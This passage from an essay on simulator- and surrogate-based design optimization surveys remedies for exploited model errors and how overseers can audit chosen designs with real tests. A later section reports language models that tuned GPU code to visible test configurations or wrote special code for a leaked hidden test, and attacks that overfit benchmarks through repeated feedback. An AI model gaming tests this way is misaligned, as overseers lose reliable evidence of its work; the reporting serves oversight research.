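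Kaiser, Eichler and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Do or Learning While Doing*, had more mixed results with a particle accelerator in Hamburg. They trained a neural network on randomized simulations to adjust five magnets until an electron beam had the desired position and size. They compared it with Bayesian optimization, which learns on the accelerator itself. The network came closer to the target in 96% of 300 simulated trials, but in only 13 of 22 real ones. Part of the drop is due to measurement, because the real screen is accurate only to about 20 micrometers, while the network's median error in simulation was 4 micrometers. Kaiser and colleagues suspect that the network also overfitted slightly to the simulator. Many of their earlier networks had done very well in simulation, but some of these did not work on the accelerator at all.

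### Noise where the simulator is weakest

Domain randomization can't vary physics that the simulator leaves out, because there is no parameter for it. In the 1990s the roboticist Nick Jakobi found a way to handle some of these errors. In *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021) credit Jakobi and colleagues with arguably the first successful transfer of a robot controller from simulation to reality, in 1995. Jakobi's team had added random noise to the simulated sensors and motors. In 1997 Jakobi proposed a much bolder hypothesis, that a controller that evolved to perform reliably in a simulator will transfer to reality however inaccurate the simulator is.

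Jakobi's method divides a simulator into two parts. The first part contains the features that the developer has modelled on reality and wants the robot to use, such as the approximate distance to a wall. The second part contains whatever the simulator needs to run but models badly, such as exactly how a wheel slips when it touches that wall. The developer varies the second part at random from trial to trial, so widely that no controller can exploit it. The developer also varies the first part, by smaller amounts, so that the controller tolerates modest errors there.

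In this case, noise is a remedy for systematic error. It makes the simulator less accurate, but it also prevents a search from exploiting the error, because a design that gains from the error in one trial loses from it in the next.

The choice of range matters, as the example with the error of 2x shows. Without noise, the search stops at x = 2 instead of at the optimum. If the developer replaces the slope of 2 with a random number between −4 and 4, the error averages zero and the search returns to the optimum. If the slope varies between 0 and 4, its average is still 2, so a search for the best average score still ends at x = 2. A search for the best worst-case score would find the optimum, because moving away from it gains nothing in trials where the slope is zero. So it matters that Jakobi asked for reliable performance and not just a high average. If the range is 1 to 3, which excludes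 the correct slope of zero, even the worst-case search ends at x = 1.

Adding noise to the badly modelled parts of a simulator also requires the developer to know which parts those are, so the method misses bugs that nobody has noticed. If the task depends on a badly modelled effect, as when a robot has to slide, the noise hides what the controller needs to learn. Muratore and colleagues add in their review that too little noise achieves nothing and too much makes learning fail.

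### When several surrogates agree

An ensemble is a group of surrogates trained separately for the same job, usually with different random starting values or different samples of the data. Developers use the members' average prediction as the score and treat disagreement between members as a warning that the score may be wrong. Suppose each member's error has a part with variance s² that all members share and an independent part with variance d². The average of m members then has an error variance of s² + d²/m, but the spread between members estimates only d², so it cannot reveal a mistake that all members share.

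Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles of reward models were harder to exploit than single reward models. Ensembles worked better when their members had gone through separate pretraining, the long first stage of a language model's training, than when only the final stage differed. Even the better ensembles could still be exploited, because all their members shared some errors.

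Engineering surrogates show the same weakness. In *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design*, Fath Lipaei, Ghaemi and Sabzikari (2025) trained five networks on 150,000 simulations of glider wings. They used the networks' disagreement to compute intervals that should each have contained the solver's result 95% of the time. On ordinary test wings, the solver's results for all 14 outputs that mattered for the design fell inside their intervals only 17.5% of the time.

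Part of this shortfall comes from requiring 14 intervals to hold at once. If errors were independent, correct 95% intervals would all hold for about 49% of wings. But when Fath Lipaei and colleagues rescaled the intervals separately for each output, the share of wings for which all 14 held rose from 17.5% to 58%, so the networks had also disagreed far too little. The networks have the same architecture and learned from resampled versions of the same data, so they probably share many errors.

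A physical law can expose some of the errors that ensemble members share. Xue, Ooi and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Uncertainty Enables Reliable AI-driven Design*, studied metasurfaces, thin sheets with a metal pattern that lets some radio frequencies through and blocks others. Their surrogate predicts both the transmitted and the reflected wave, and electromagnetic theory fixes the relation between them. The more a prediction violates this relation, the less they trust it. On 1,000 test designs, the violation was about as good a guide to the surrogate's actual error as the disagreement among ten networks, with rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.75, and it needed only one network. The check can't catch every error, because a wrong transmission and a wrong reflection can still satisfy the relation together.

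### Staying close to the data

If a surrogate is least reliable for unfamiliar designs, a designer can avoid them or give them lower scores. Trabucco, Kumar, Geng and Levine (2021) train the surrogate itself to give lower scores in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*. During training, they repeatedly run a gradient search for designs with higher predicted scores. They then adjust the surrogate to predict lower values for the designs the search reached, which are likely to exploit its errors, and higher values for designs in the data, while still fitting the known results. Because no new experiments check the designs the search reached, the procedure also lowers the scores of any that really are better than anything in the data.

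Fath Lipaei and colleagues leave their surrogate as it is and add two safeguards. The first is conformal calibration, which uses fresh data to set how much to widen the surrogate's prediction intervals. For each of 15,000 wings that the surrogate's networks had not trained on, they divided the error in each of the 14 outputs by the sum of the networks' spread for that output and a small constant, then recorded the largest ratio. The largest ratio was below 3.34 for 95% of the wings, so they extended every interval to 3.34 times that sum on either side of the prediction. All 14 intervals then contained the correct values for 94.7% of new ordinary wings, but for only 73.8% of wings chosen for extreme shapes or flight conditions.

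The second safeguard is a distance limit, which rejects a wing if its average distance from the 20 most similar training examples exceeds a threshold that 95% of the calibration wings stayed within. The search also evaluates every remaining wing by the pessimistic end of its intervals.

Fath Lipaei and colleagues ran 20 of the resulting wings through the solver at three speeds each, for 60 runs. The calibrated intervals contained the solver's results in 58 runs, compared with 10 for the uncorrected intervals, and all 60 runs met every hard requirement. They do not claim that this proves a general guarantee. Conformal calibration assumes that new wings come from the same distribution as the calibration wings, but wings chosen by an optimizer do not. The checks also used the same solver that produced the training data, a simple program that ignores the air's viscosity, so they do not measure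 the solver's own error.

Affinita, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of removing a similar limit in *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control*. They optimized the wing and flight path of a small glider together, using a surrogate that gives each prediction a confidence between 0 and 1, and normally required at least 0.6. When the glider had to land in the shortest distance, dropping this requirement improved the predicted score by 17%, but the confidence fell almost to zero and the wing's upper surface crossed its lower one. XFoil, the slower program that the surrogate imitates, found no solution in 92% of the conditions near the flight path. As in WingBench, a failed calculation alone doesn't show that a wing is bad, but a wing whose surfaces cross can't be built. With the limit in place, XFoil and the surrogate differed by a median of only 3.5%.

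### The price of caution

All these methods reject some good designs because they are new. Of the 16,384 wings that Fath Lipaei and colleagues considered, the distance limit alone would have excluded 18%. The requirement that the whole lift interval stay within 5% of the aircraft's weight would have excluded 71%. Among the wings they checked, the largest actual mismatch was 2.4%, so some of the excluded wings would probably have been within 5% too. Nobody ran the solver on the rejected wings, so the number of good designs among them is unknown.

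A limit could lose a lot of value by excluding real discoveries. In the earlier pair of simulators that produce identical scores, one design in 100,000 gets 10 extra points, either from a bug or from a real discovery. If a limit excludes all such designs, the top-scoring design out of a million is worth 3.4 either way. Without the limit, it is worth 1.1 with the bug and 11.1 with the discovery. An overseer who has to decide without a real test benefits from the limit only if a bug is more than 77% likely. If a failed design would also cause damage, the limit is worth having at a lower probability of a bug.

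Some limits reject fewer good designs than others. Affinita and colleagues require confidence only near the speeds and angles on the glider's current best flight path, and they update this region as the design changes. Requiring confidence in all conditions would reject good wings because of conditions they never meet. But no distance limit helps against a flaw among familiar designs, like the one in the 1,000-parameter example.

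### Rechecking as the search goes on

Caution uses only data that the designer already has. A search can also buy new information by running a more accurate simulator at intervals and using the result to decide how far to trust the surrogate. Alexandrov and colleagues (1998) worked this out in *A Trust-Region Framework for Managing the Use of Approximation Models in Optimization*. Let S be the surrogate and F the accurate simulator. From the current design x, the search may take a step s no longer than Δ, the radius of the trust region. Each round has four stages:

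1. The program corrects the surrogate so that its value and gradient at x agree with those of F.

2. It looks for the step within the radius that raises the corrected surrogate most.

3. It runs the accurate simulator on the new design and divides the actual gain by the predicted one:

   r = (F(x + s) − F(x)) / (S(x + s) − S(x)).

4. It moves to the new design if F has improved, and adjusts the radius. A common rule halves Δ if r is below 0.1, doubles it up to a fixed maximum if r is above 0.75, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

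A surrogate that predicts well thus earns longer steps, and one that the search has begun to exploit gets shorter ones.

The method converges because of the correction in the first stage. If S has the right value and slope at x, and neither function curves too sharply, the surrogate's error within the region is at most proportional to Δ², while the gain available from a slope is proportional to Δ. Halving Δ therefore halves the possible gain but quarters the possible error, so after enough halvings a step must succeed unless F is already flat at x. If F has an upper limit and each step achieves a fixed share of what a step straight up the slope would gain, the search reaches designs where the slope of F is arbitrarily close to zero.

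Without the correction, the search can stop in the wrong place. In the example where the accurate result falls by x²/2 and the surrogate adds an error of 2x, the surrogate still rises with x at x = 1, while the accurate result falls. Each step chosen using the surrogate makes the design worse, so the program rejects it and halves the radius, and the search never leaves x = 1. Correcting the slope would send the search back to the optimum at once.

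This guarantee applies to F, not to the true value. A trust region removes the surrogate error at the final design but leaves the solver error. If F is a solver that overrates checkerboards, the search may converge to a checkerboard. The search may also stop at a mediocre design that no small change improves.

The method also does not apply directly to designs without gradients, such as the metasurfaces that Xue and colleagues designed. Each has an 18 by 18 grid of squares that are either metal or empty, and the symmetry they required leaves about 35 trillion possible patterns. They searched these with a swarm of candidate patterns that moved through the space for 30 rounds. A run succeeded if at least one of its selected patterns came close enough to the target in an accurate solver. They ran each method 100 times on two targets, one that blocks a band of frequencies and one that lets a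 band through.

| How the swarm chose its direction | Success, blocking a band | Success, passing a band |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate score, with the whole swarm drawn to one champion | 10% | 0% |
| Surrogate score, without a shared champion | 28% | 99% |
| Towards uncertain patterns, with solver checks only at the end | 23–24% | 96–99% |
| Uncertainty, with one solver check per round guiding the search | 45–52% | 100% |
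| Solver score for every pattern | 79% | 100% |

The first method did badly because a pattern that the surrogate greatly overrated could become the champion early and attract all the others. Part of the improvement in the second row may simply be because a swarm without a shared champion sends the solver a different pattern in nearly every round, while the first method may send the same one many times.

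The comparison between the third and fourth rows is fairer, since the methods in both rows check about 30 patterns per run. Using the results of those checks during the search roughly doubled the success rate on the harder target, much as feedback from the flow solver helped the evolutionary search in WingBench. Uncertainty estimates alone did no better than the surrogate score. The faster of the two methods in the fourth row took 158 seconds per run, compared with 1,419 for solving every pattern.

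### Learning which designs will transfer

Koos, Mouret and Doncieux (2013), in *The Transferability Approach*, use real tests in place of an accurate solver. They observed that the best simulated scores for robot controllers often depend on badly modelled effects, so the goals of a high score and successful transfer conflict. Their evolutionary search therefore optimizes both the simulated score and transferability, which measures how closely the robot's real behaviour would match the simulation.

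Measuring transferability for every controller would take thousands of robot experiments, so the program tests only a few controllers on the robot during the search. It records how far reality and simulation differ and fits a surrogate to these differences. It then uses the surrogate to estimate transferability for all the other controllers and keeps the controllers with the best combinations of the two goals. About ten experiments were enough for a navigation task on a small wheeled robot and for a walking task on a four-legged robot.

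Like Kennedy and O'Hagan's method, this approach learns the gap between simulator and reality from real tests. But Koos and colleagues use it to avoid designs with a large gap, not to correct their scores. This is easier, because the estimate only has to indicate that the simulator is wrong about a behaviour, not what would happen instead. Ten experiments can still reveal only errors that extend over many similar behaviours, so the surrogate will miss a narrow flaw that lies between the tested ones.

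### A second simulator

An overseer can also score the finished designs in a simulator that the search never used. Suppose each of the two simulators overrates one design in 100,000, and the overseer uses the lower of the two scores. The benefit depends almost entirely on how many flaws the simulators share.

| Share of the first simulator's flawed designs that also fool the second | Chance that a pool of a million contains a design that fools both |
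|---|---|
| None beyond coincidence | 0.01% |
| 1% | 10% |
| 10% | 63% |
| 100% | over 99.9% |

Two programs that share a tenth of their flaws are far from independent in a long search. Rescoring the docked molecules worked because the second method treated water differently from the first.

Robot simulators also differ in useful ways. In their review, Muratore and colleagues recall seeing notable differences between two physics engines when they moved a controller trained in one to the other. They attribute such differences mainly to the numerical solvers and the models of contact and friction, which a controller could also plausibly exploit. But they also note that simulators often underestimate friction because it is hard to model. A controller whose commands are too weak to move the real robot could therefore pass in both engines.

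Keeping the second simulator out of the search matters as much as choosing one that differs from the first. If the designer sees both scores, it can optimize both by looking for designs that both simulators overrate.

### Robots from inaccurate simulators

Some evidence suggests that a more accurate simulator is not always the best protection. Jakobi made simulators less accurate on purpose and got controllers that worked. Muratore and colleagues report in their review that object detectors became more robust after training on images with random colour patterns that no real object has. They know of no similar evidence for impossible physics, such as objects with negative mass.

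*Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality* (Anand, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) goes further and tunes the simulator to produce controllers that perform well in reality, rather than to predict reality accurately. An inner loop trains a controller in the simulator. An outer loop tests that controller in the real environment and adjusts the simulator's parameters to make the next controller perform better there. The simulator can serve this purpose even if it predicts the consequences of actions badly, as long as the best action in simulation is also the best in reality in every situation.

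They illustrate this with a small quadcopter that has to hover at a given point. The simulator started with half the correct mass, and controllers trained in it hovered in the wrong place. After the outer loop adjusted the simulator, the controller was nearly optimal, even though the simulated mass was still wrong. The evidence is modest, because the "real" quadcopter was another copy of the same simulator and a small adjustment was enough for this task. Training the controller further in the "real" environment also narrowed the gap, so the inaccurate simulator was not essential.

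A simulator can lead to the right choice of design even if its score for that design is wrong, as happens when every score is off by the same constant. Anand and colleagues tune their simulator only so that it leads to the right choice, so an overseer can't use its score to predict how well the chosen controller will perform. The evidence that the controller works comes from the outer-loop trials.

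### The remedies compared

The table lists what each remedy can and can't do. None of the remedies works against a flaw that nobody suspects, that every available simulator shares and that occurs among familiar designs. Only real tests of the chosen designs can reveal such a flaw.

| Remedy | Error it addresses | Measured result | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| More seeds | Sampling noise | Removes the luck from a champion's score | Leaves every systematic error in place |
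| Domain randomization | Wrong parameters | Most controllers worked on two real machines where ordinary ones nearly always failed | All simulators lack the same physics, or the range excludes the true value |
| Noise on badly modelled parts | Known weak spots, including some missing physics | Arguably the first transfer of a robot controller to reality | The developer doesn't know about the weak spot, or the task depends on it |
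| Ensemble disagreement | Surrogate errors that differ between members | Uncorrected intervals held in 10 of 60 runs | Members share an error and agree |
| Calibrated intervals | Overconfident surrogates | Intervals held in 58 of 60 runs | The search leaves the calibrated distribution |
| Conservative scores and distance limits | Surrogate errors far from the data | Median error of 3.5% with a confidence limit, while most checks failed without it | Good new designs drop out, and nearby flaws remain |
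| Trust regions and rechecking | Surrogate error | Success on a hard target rose from about 24% to about 50% | The accurate simulator is wrong too |
| Transferability approach | Broad errors of any origin | About ten robot experiments were enough | A narrow flaw lies between the tested behaviours |
| Second simulator | Flaws specific to one program | None of the 39 docked molecules that rescoring rejected was active | The programs share flaws, or the search uses both |
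| Tuning the simulator on real performance | Errors that change the choice of design | A nearly optimal quadcopter controller, in simulation only | The score no longer predicts the true value |

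## What can an overseer conclude from a good simulated score?

An overseer can rarely run a real test of every design. In their August preprint *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, Ma and Zhao (2026) work out what a few real tests can establish about the designs a surrogate will later be used to select. The surrogate's average accuracy is a poor guide to those later designs, and real tests of its top-scoring designs are a much better one.

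### Accurate on average, wrong about the champion

Engineers often judge a surrogate by R², the share of the variation in true values that its predictions account for, which is 1 for a perfect surrogate. Suppose that half of 10,000 designs are worth 1 and half are worth 0, and a surrogate scores them all correctly except for one worthless design, which it scores 1.1. Its R² is 0.9995, but it selects that worthless design as the best. A surrogate that returned ten times the true value of every design would have an R² of −161 but would always select a design worth 1.

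The mean squared error has the same weakness. Suppose one design out of 100 is worth 1 and the rest are worth nothing. If a surrogate is off by 0.2 on every design, the best design still gets the highest score, because it scores at least 0.8 and the others score at most 0.2. If a surrogate is instead exact for 99 designs but gives one worthless design a score of 2, its mean squared error is the same, but the worthless design gets the highest score and is selected.

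Selection depends only on the order of the scores. Ma and Zhao prove that a surrogate's top-scoring design is within ε of the best design in every possible pool exactly when the surrogate always gives the higher score to the better of two designs that differ in quality by more than ε. Checking whether the surrogate ordered two designs correctly takes about as many real tests as comparing them directly, so an overseer can't save tests by checking one pair at a time. An audit of a surrogate therefore saves tests only if its result applies to many later decisions.

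### Predictions propose, tests certify

An overseer can still use an untrustworthy surrogate to decide what to test next. Under Ma and Zhao's rule, the overseer may use predictions freely to guide the search but must base any certified conclusion about a design on real tests. A bad surrogate then wastes tests, but the conclusions remain as reliable as the tests, even if someone built the surrogate to mislead.

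They use two designs to show what can happen without this rule. Design A is worth 0 and design B is worth 1, but the surrogate predicts 1 for A and 0 for B. A program that records each prediction as if it were a measurement adds the same two wrong values to its data every round. Its confidence intervals narrow as these records accumulate, and it soon certifies A as the better design without running a real test.

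In one experiment, a search guided by a good surrogate reached the target quality after 94 real tests, while a random search needed 204. A surrogate trained only on below-average designs made the search slower than random for most of the test budget, but the tested results were still valid. When Ma and Zhao relied on such a surrogate without testing its choice, the surrogate predicted a score of 0.43, but the design scored 0.34.

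The rule allows simulated results that are calibrated against real ones. To estimate a robot's average performance over many situations, an overseer can simulate thousands of them, run the real robot in a random few, and add the average gap (real minus simulated) to the simulated average. The precision of the estimate depends on how much the gap varies between situations. If its variance is a quarter of the variance in the robot's performance, 25 real trials are as informative as 100 would be without the simulator. If the gap varies more than the performance does, the simulator makes the estimate less precise than the real trials alone would.

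Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, combine simulated and real results differently. Before each real trial, their program uses a set of randomized simulators to bet on whether the result will be above or below the running average. A larger bet gives the trial more weight, and the final estimate is a weighted average of the real results alone. They prove that this estimate has a smaller expected squared error than a plain average only if the weights reduce the variance by more than the square of the bias they introduce. This condition is demanding because unequal weights can only increase the variance if all trials are equally variable, so the large bets have to fall on trials with less variable results.

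Both methods estimate the performance of one robot with a fixed controller. The overseer can't use them to predict how the next controller will perform, and 25 trials would probably miss a situation that makes the robot fail but occurs once in 1,000 trials.

### Testing champions

If an overseer will use many champions but can test only some of them, Ma and Zhao recommend an audit that imitates the real choice. The overseer draws a fresh pool, uses the surrogate to choose the champion, tests it, and repeats with a new pool.

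Suppose one design in 1,000 is flawed, flawed designs outscore all others, and each pool holds 1,000 designs. The chance that a pool contains a flawed design is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%, so the top-scoring design is flawed in 63% of pools.

| Real tests | Chance of revealing the flaw, random designs | Chance of revealing the flaw, champions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 99.3% |
| 100 | 10% | practically 100% |
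| 1,000 | 63% | practically 100% |

Clean results from champions are also more informative than clean results from random designs. If 300 champions in a row pass, the overseer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of champions are flawed. To conclude the same from random designs, the overseer would have to show that fewer than one design in 100,000 is flawed, which takes about 300,000 clean tests. Auditing champions takes about 300,000 simulated scores, but only 300 real tests.

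Tests of random designs can also make a surrogate look worse than it is. In Ma and Zhao's experiments, some surrogates overrated up to a third of random designs by more than the tolerance, yet the design they scored highest in a large pool was almost never overrated. The clearest example is a pair of linear surrogates, trained the same way for the same task, that overrated 24.7% and 25.2% of random designs. In pools of 1,000, the first surrogate's top-scoring design was never overrated, while the second's always was.

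Ma and Zhao call a passed audit a license. In one version, the overseer tests the champions of 120 pools and uses the 12th-lowest result as a floor, which gives 95% confidence that at most 20% of later champions will fall below it. They compared this with a conventional floor calibrated on 120 random designs, across 16 combinations of task, surrogate and training data. The conventional floor was about as reliable as intended for random designs, but in the worst combination 99% of champions fell below it. At most 15% of champions fell below the floor from the champion audit in any combination.

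It takes many more tests to show that a champion is nearly the best design in its pool. For pools of 100, Ma and Zhao's audit needs at least 5,990 real tests, even if every result is favourable, to show that the champion falls short of the best design by more than the tolerance at most 10% of the time. They prove that no other audit can do much better in the worst case. Any design that the surrogate rates poorly could be excellent, and only real tests could rule this out. Most overseers can do without this guarantee because they only need to know whether a design is good enough.

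### What the experiments measured

Ma and Zhao's designs were settings and architectures for machine-learning models, and the real test was training each model and measuring its performance. They had the results for all 17,353 options in three tasks, including 15,625 neural networks from the public benchmark NAS-Bench-201, so they could calculate exactly how much each surrogate's choices lost.

They fitted 432 surrogates and compared several statistics with the average loss from choosing the champion of a pool of 100. Their own statistic is the chance that a newly drawn design beats the champion of a separate pool by more than the tolerance. Each round of measurement takes two real tests. The ranges below cover three tasks, each with two kinds of training data.

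| Statistic | Rank correlation with the loss |
|---|---|
| Champion statistic, very many rounds | 0.89 to 0.99 |
| Champion statistic, 120 rounds | 0.80 to 0.94 |
| Share of random pairs in the wrong order | 0.56 to 0.86 |
| R² | 0.33 to 0.80 |

The first row is partly circular, as Ma and Zhao acknowledge, because with so many rounds the statistic nearly measures the loss itself. The second row is the fairer comparison, and the champion statistic was still better than R² in every condition there.

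Ma and Zhao also measured how many tests an audited surrogate saves. Random search needs an average of 100 real tests to find a neural network in the top 1%. Champions from pools of 100 were in the top 1% about a quarter of the time, so each success took about four tests, a 25-fold saving. Counting the 200 results that trained the surrogate and the 120 tests in the audit, the saving is 14-fold for a project that needs 100 such designs and 6-fold for one that needs 25. A project that needs fewer than four would need fewer tests without the surrogate. Random search also doesn't learn from its results, and Ma and Zhao note that a search that does could close part of the gap.

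These experiments suit the method unusually well because the pools were random draws from a fixed list, no designer adapted to anything, and nobody had to build a physical object. Ma and Zhao had not released the experiment code and data when they posted the preprint. Their proofs don't depend on the experiments but do assume the same kind of stable, repeatable search.

### When an audit expires

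A champion audit covers one trained surrogate, one source of proposals and one pool size. If the developer retrains the surrogate, the audit's conclusion no longer applies, and under Ma and Zhao's rule, the surrogate's own predictions can't re-establish it.

A small change in the proposals can greatly increase the share of flawed champions. Suppose an audit finds that 1% of champions from pools of 1,000 are flawed, and the designer then starts drawing, on average, one proposal in 1,000 from a new source. About 63% of pools will contain at least one such proposal. If the surrogate greatly overrates these proposals, the share of flawed champions rises from 1% to about 64%.

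Ma and Zhao found much slower decay when they mixed extra weak neural networks into the pools. No surrogate had more than 20% of its champions fall below the old floor until about a fifth of the proposals had been replaced. But weak designs seldom become champions unless the surrogate overrates them, and the experiment did not include a search moving towards a flaw, which would add weak designs that the surrogate does overrate. Repeating the 120 tests restored the guarantee all 48 times they tried it, so an overseer who can easily run more real tests can easily renew the guarantee.

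A stronger search also invalidates the audit. Suppose a flawed design wins whenever one appears in the pool, and 1% of champions are flawed at the audited pool size. The share rises to about 10% with pools ten times as large and about 63% with pools a hundred times as large. The increase can be even steeper, because a flaw too small to win in a short search, and therefore missed by an audit of short searches, may win in a long one.

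With an adaptive designer, drawing a new pool means repeating the whole search with the same computing budget and the same access to scores. If each search takes a month, 300 consecutive searches take 25 years. Five searches are more realistic and would probably expose a flaw that affects most champions, but if none of the five reveals a flaw, 45% of champions could still be flawed.

### When the designer learns from the tests

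A designer that sees the results of real tests can use them to improve its designs, as the optimizers in WingBench did. It can also learn what the tests fail to cover. This does no harm if the overseer can test a design in all the conditions it will meet, because the result is then the design's true value. In practice, the overseer tests only a few loads, temperatures or situations, and a designer that knows which ones can tailor its designs to them.

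*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) reports this in software. Three language models repeatedly rewrote programs for graphics chips to make them faster. They were given the results for some configurations, and Gallego tested the final programs in one more. Of 53 programs that were at least 5% faster in the visible configurations, 16 did not keep the gain in the extra one. One of them was eight times as fast as the original in the visible configurations but 10% slower in the extra one. Gallego attributes 11 of the 16 failures to programs that were tuned to the visible configurations and were slow or wrong in others. Two more failures were harmless and occurred because the hardware was already at its limit.

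Three of the task descriptions mistakenly disclosed the hidden configuration. In four cases, a model wrote special code for it and passed the hidden test. When Gallego repeated the runs without this information, the special code disappeared. One program that had been 2.3 times as fast as the original in the hidden configuration now ran slower than the original. A designer that knows what a test will be can defeat it without seeing any test results.

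Repeated feedback can leak the same information. In *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (2026), an attacker could submit up to 8,000 changes to a model and see each one's score on the same 200 hidden examples. The attacker overfitted the model to those examples in all 20 runs. Using fresh examples, rounding the scores or releasing only one result prevented the overfitting.

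The amount of feedback the overseer gives on each submission also matters. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) attacked four collections of language-model tests with thousands of submissions. When the attacker saw an overall score only if it set a new record, its final entry ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-back ones in about half of the trials. When the attacker saw results for each task, this happened in 95% of trials, even though it saw them only for entries that no earlier one had matched or beaten on every task. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often normal development, as opposed to a deliberate attack, would run into the problem. They cite a review of more than a hundred machine-learning competitions that found little severe overfitting from ordinary use.

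An overseer who tests a handful of physical objects reveals far less than these leaderboards did. It is still safest to use some real tests to guide the search and keep others for the final decision. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a procedure that remains valid over many rounds if the developer freezes each candidate before the overseer collects a new test sample. The procedure divides the permitted risk of error among the candidates, which increases the number of tests required. If ten audits share a 5% risk equally, each must test about 530 champions without finding a flaw, instead of 300, to show that fewer than 1% of champions are flawed.

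### Where to spend scarce tests

Champion tests show where a surrogate overrates the designs selected by its scores, but they don't reveal good designs that it underrates, because those never become champions.

Parikh and colleagues study this problem in a business that uses a simulator to help make decisions. If a store follows the simulator's recommendation and sells out, its managers learn that customers wanted everything on the shelf, but not whether a larger order would also have sold out. If demand has changed since the simulator was calibrated, ordinary sales data may never show it. In their example, one action keeps the same value while an untried alternative steadily improves. The loss from never trying the alternative grows with the square of the time it has been the better choice.

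Extra tests are not always worthwhile, though. Parikh and colleagues prove that they can't improve the expected result if the simulator is still correct. They also don't help if data from normal operation already determine the best action. They can be worthwhile when normal data can't distinguish the possible changes, or when the system keeps changing faster than the simulator can be updated. To detect a change, the operator always has to try actions that will be worse if nothing has changed. If the operator wants to detect a change 90% of the time with a 5% false-alarm rate, the expected loss in an unchanged system is at least 85% of the loss from one bad trial.

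They recommend experimenting on a limited group for a fixed period if mistakes are expensive and the system may not have changed. The operator sets a budget for the loss in advance. But that loss is calculated with the simulator, so the true loss can exceed the budget if the simulator is wrong about the actions under test. In their model of a fleet of vending machines, where even the "real" machines were simulated, experiments did best in most cases where mistakes were expensive and demand had shifted at many machines. When mistakes were cheap, following the original simulator's advice earned within a few per cent of the best strategy.

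Real tests can also supply training data for the surrogate. In a simulated problem with 12,000 designs, Ma and Zhao needed 600 training results from randomly chosen designs to make the surrogate good enough for a license on its ranking. They needed 1,800 when they mostly tested the designs with the highest predictions, because those tests were concentrated in a few misleading regions and the surrogate learned little about the rest. An overseer should therefore test a wide range of designs when training a surrogate and focus on champions when auditing it.

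### When there is nothing to test

This approach depends on the overseer being able to run a real test and interpret its result correctly. Ma and Zhao describe an automated laboratory that used a surrogate's rankings as a guide and reported dozens of new compounds within weeks. Independent scientists re-examined the evidence and concluded that most were misidentified or already known.

Some artifacts fail too slowly for a useful audit. If a flaw makes a medical implant break in its eighth year, an overseer who tests 300 champions for one year each will see all of them pass. Heat or heavier loads can speed up ageing, but an accelerated test is itself a model of the slow process, with errors that a designer may learn to exploit. By the end of an eight-year test, the developer will probably have replaced both the designer and the surrogate, so the license will cover a system no longer in use.

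Other artifacts, such as a flood barrier for a particular city, allow only one attempt. The overseer can test the barrier's parts, or build smaller barriers that the same designer proposed, and hope that the simulator's errors are similar at full size. This kind of extrapolation failed for O'Hagan's simple machine. Clean tests are good evidence about the small barriers, but how much the overseer can infer about the large one depends on a physical argument that the same effects dominate at both sizes. The tests can't provide that argument.

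### The overseer's options

An overseer who can't run enough real tests can limit the search. In the earlier example with the rare bug, a search that stops at a thousand designs ends with a better champion than one that continues to a million. Auditing the surrogate's ranking also takes fewer tests with a smaller pool, because the number needed is proportional to the pool size. But if the simulator has no such bug, the overseer gives up good designs by limiting the search. The overseer usually doesn't know how rare the flaws are, so any limit is partly a guess. A limit also doesn't stop a designer that already knows about the bug.

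The overseer can also ask for an explanation that reviewers can check without using the score. An engineer who asked why a checkerboard was so stiff would notice its weak corners, and an energy calculation would show that a simulated robot was gaining energy from collisions. Such checks can distinguish a bug from a discovery with the same score.

The check has to be very strict if exploitation is common. In the earlier case, 91% of the designs that pass the score threshold are exploitative. If reviewers accept the explanations for 90% of the honest designs and 10% of the exploitative ones, slightly more than half of the accepted designs are still exploitative. Reviewers would have to reject 99% of the exploitative designs to reduce this share to about 10%.

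Gallego's programs show that such a check can fail. Many contained an obvious branch for the visible configurations, and one model had described its branch as a fast path for the benchmark case. Another program had no such branch, but it ran twice as fast in the visible mode and three times slower in the hidden one, only because of how the compiler combined its parts. The model's reasoning never mentioned the hidden mode. Explanations also take up experts' time, and an overseer who insists on them will reject some good designs that nobody understands yet. If the designer's reward depends on acceptance, it is also rewarded for explanations that convince the overseer, whether or not they are correct.

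In staged deployment, the overseer tests the design by deploying a few real units under light loads, and expands only if they work. If ten units run without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. With a hundred units, it could be as high as 3%. Staging works well for failures that appear quickly and affect one unit at a time, and the limited group in Parikh and colleagues' experiments is a similar safeguard. It delays full deployment, though, and the early failures may do harm. It gives little protection if every unit fails in the same rare storm or after the same eight years, because running even a thousand copies of a design in mild weather provides almost no evidence about how it will perform in the storm. Staging isn't possible for the flood barrier.

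The last option is to decline the design. If a sound design brings a gain of G and a flawed one causes a loss of L, accepting is worthwhile on average only if the probability of a flaw is below G/(G + L). When the loss is a hundred times the gain, this limit is about 1%. An overseer who relies on an audit alone needs about 300 clean champion tests to show that the probability is that low, and for an artifact that allows only one attempt, those tests may be impossible. In that case, no simulated score is enough by itself to justify building the artifact.

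Declining designs also does harm, because some of them would have worked and people go without their benefits. The overseer can reduce this harm by accepting a more conventional design whose score lies in a range that real tests have already covered. The designer can also keep proposing candidates for real tests, since under Ma and Zhao's rule no one has to trust a surrogate that is only used to suggest what to test next.
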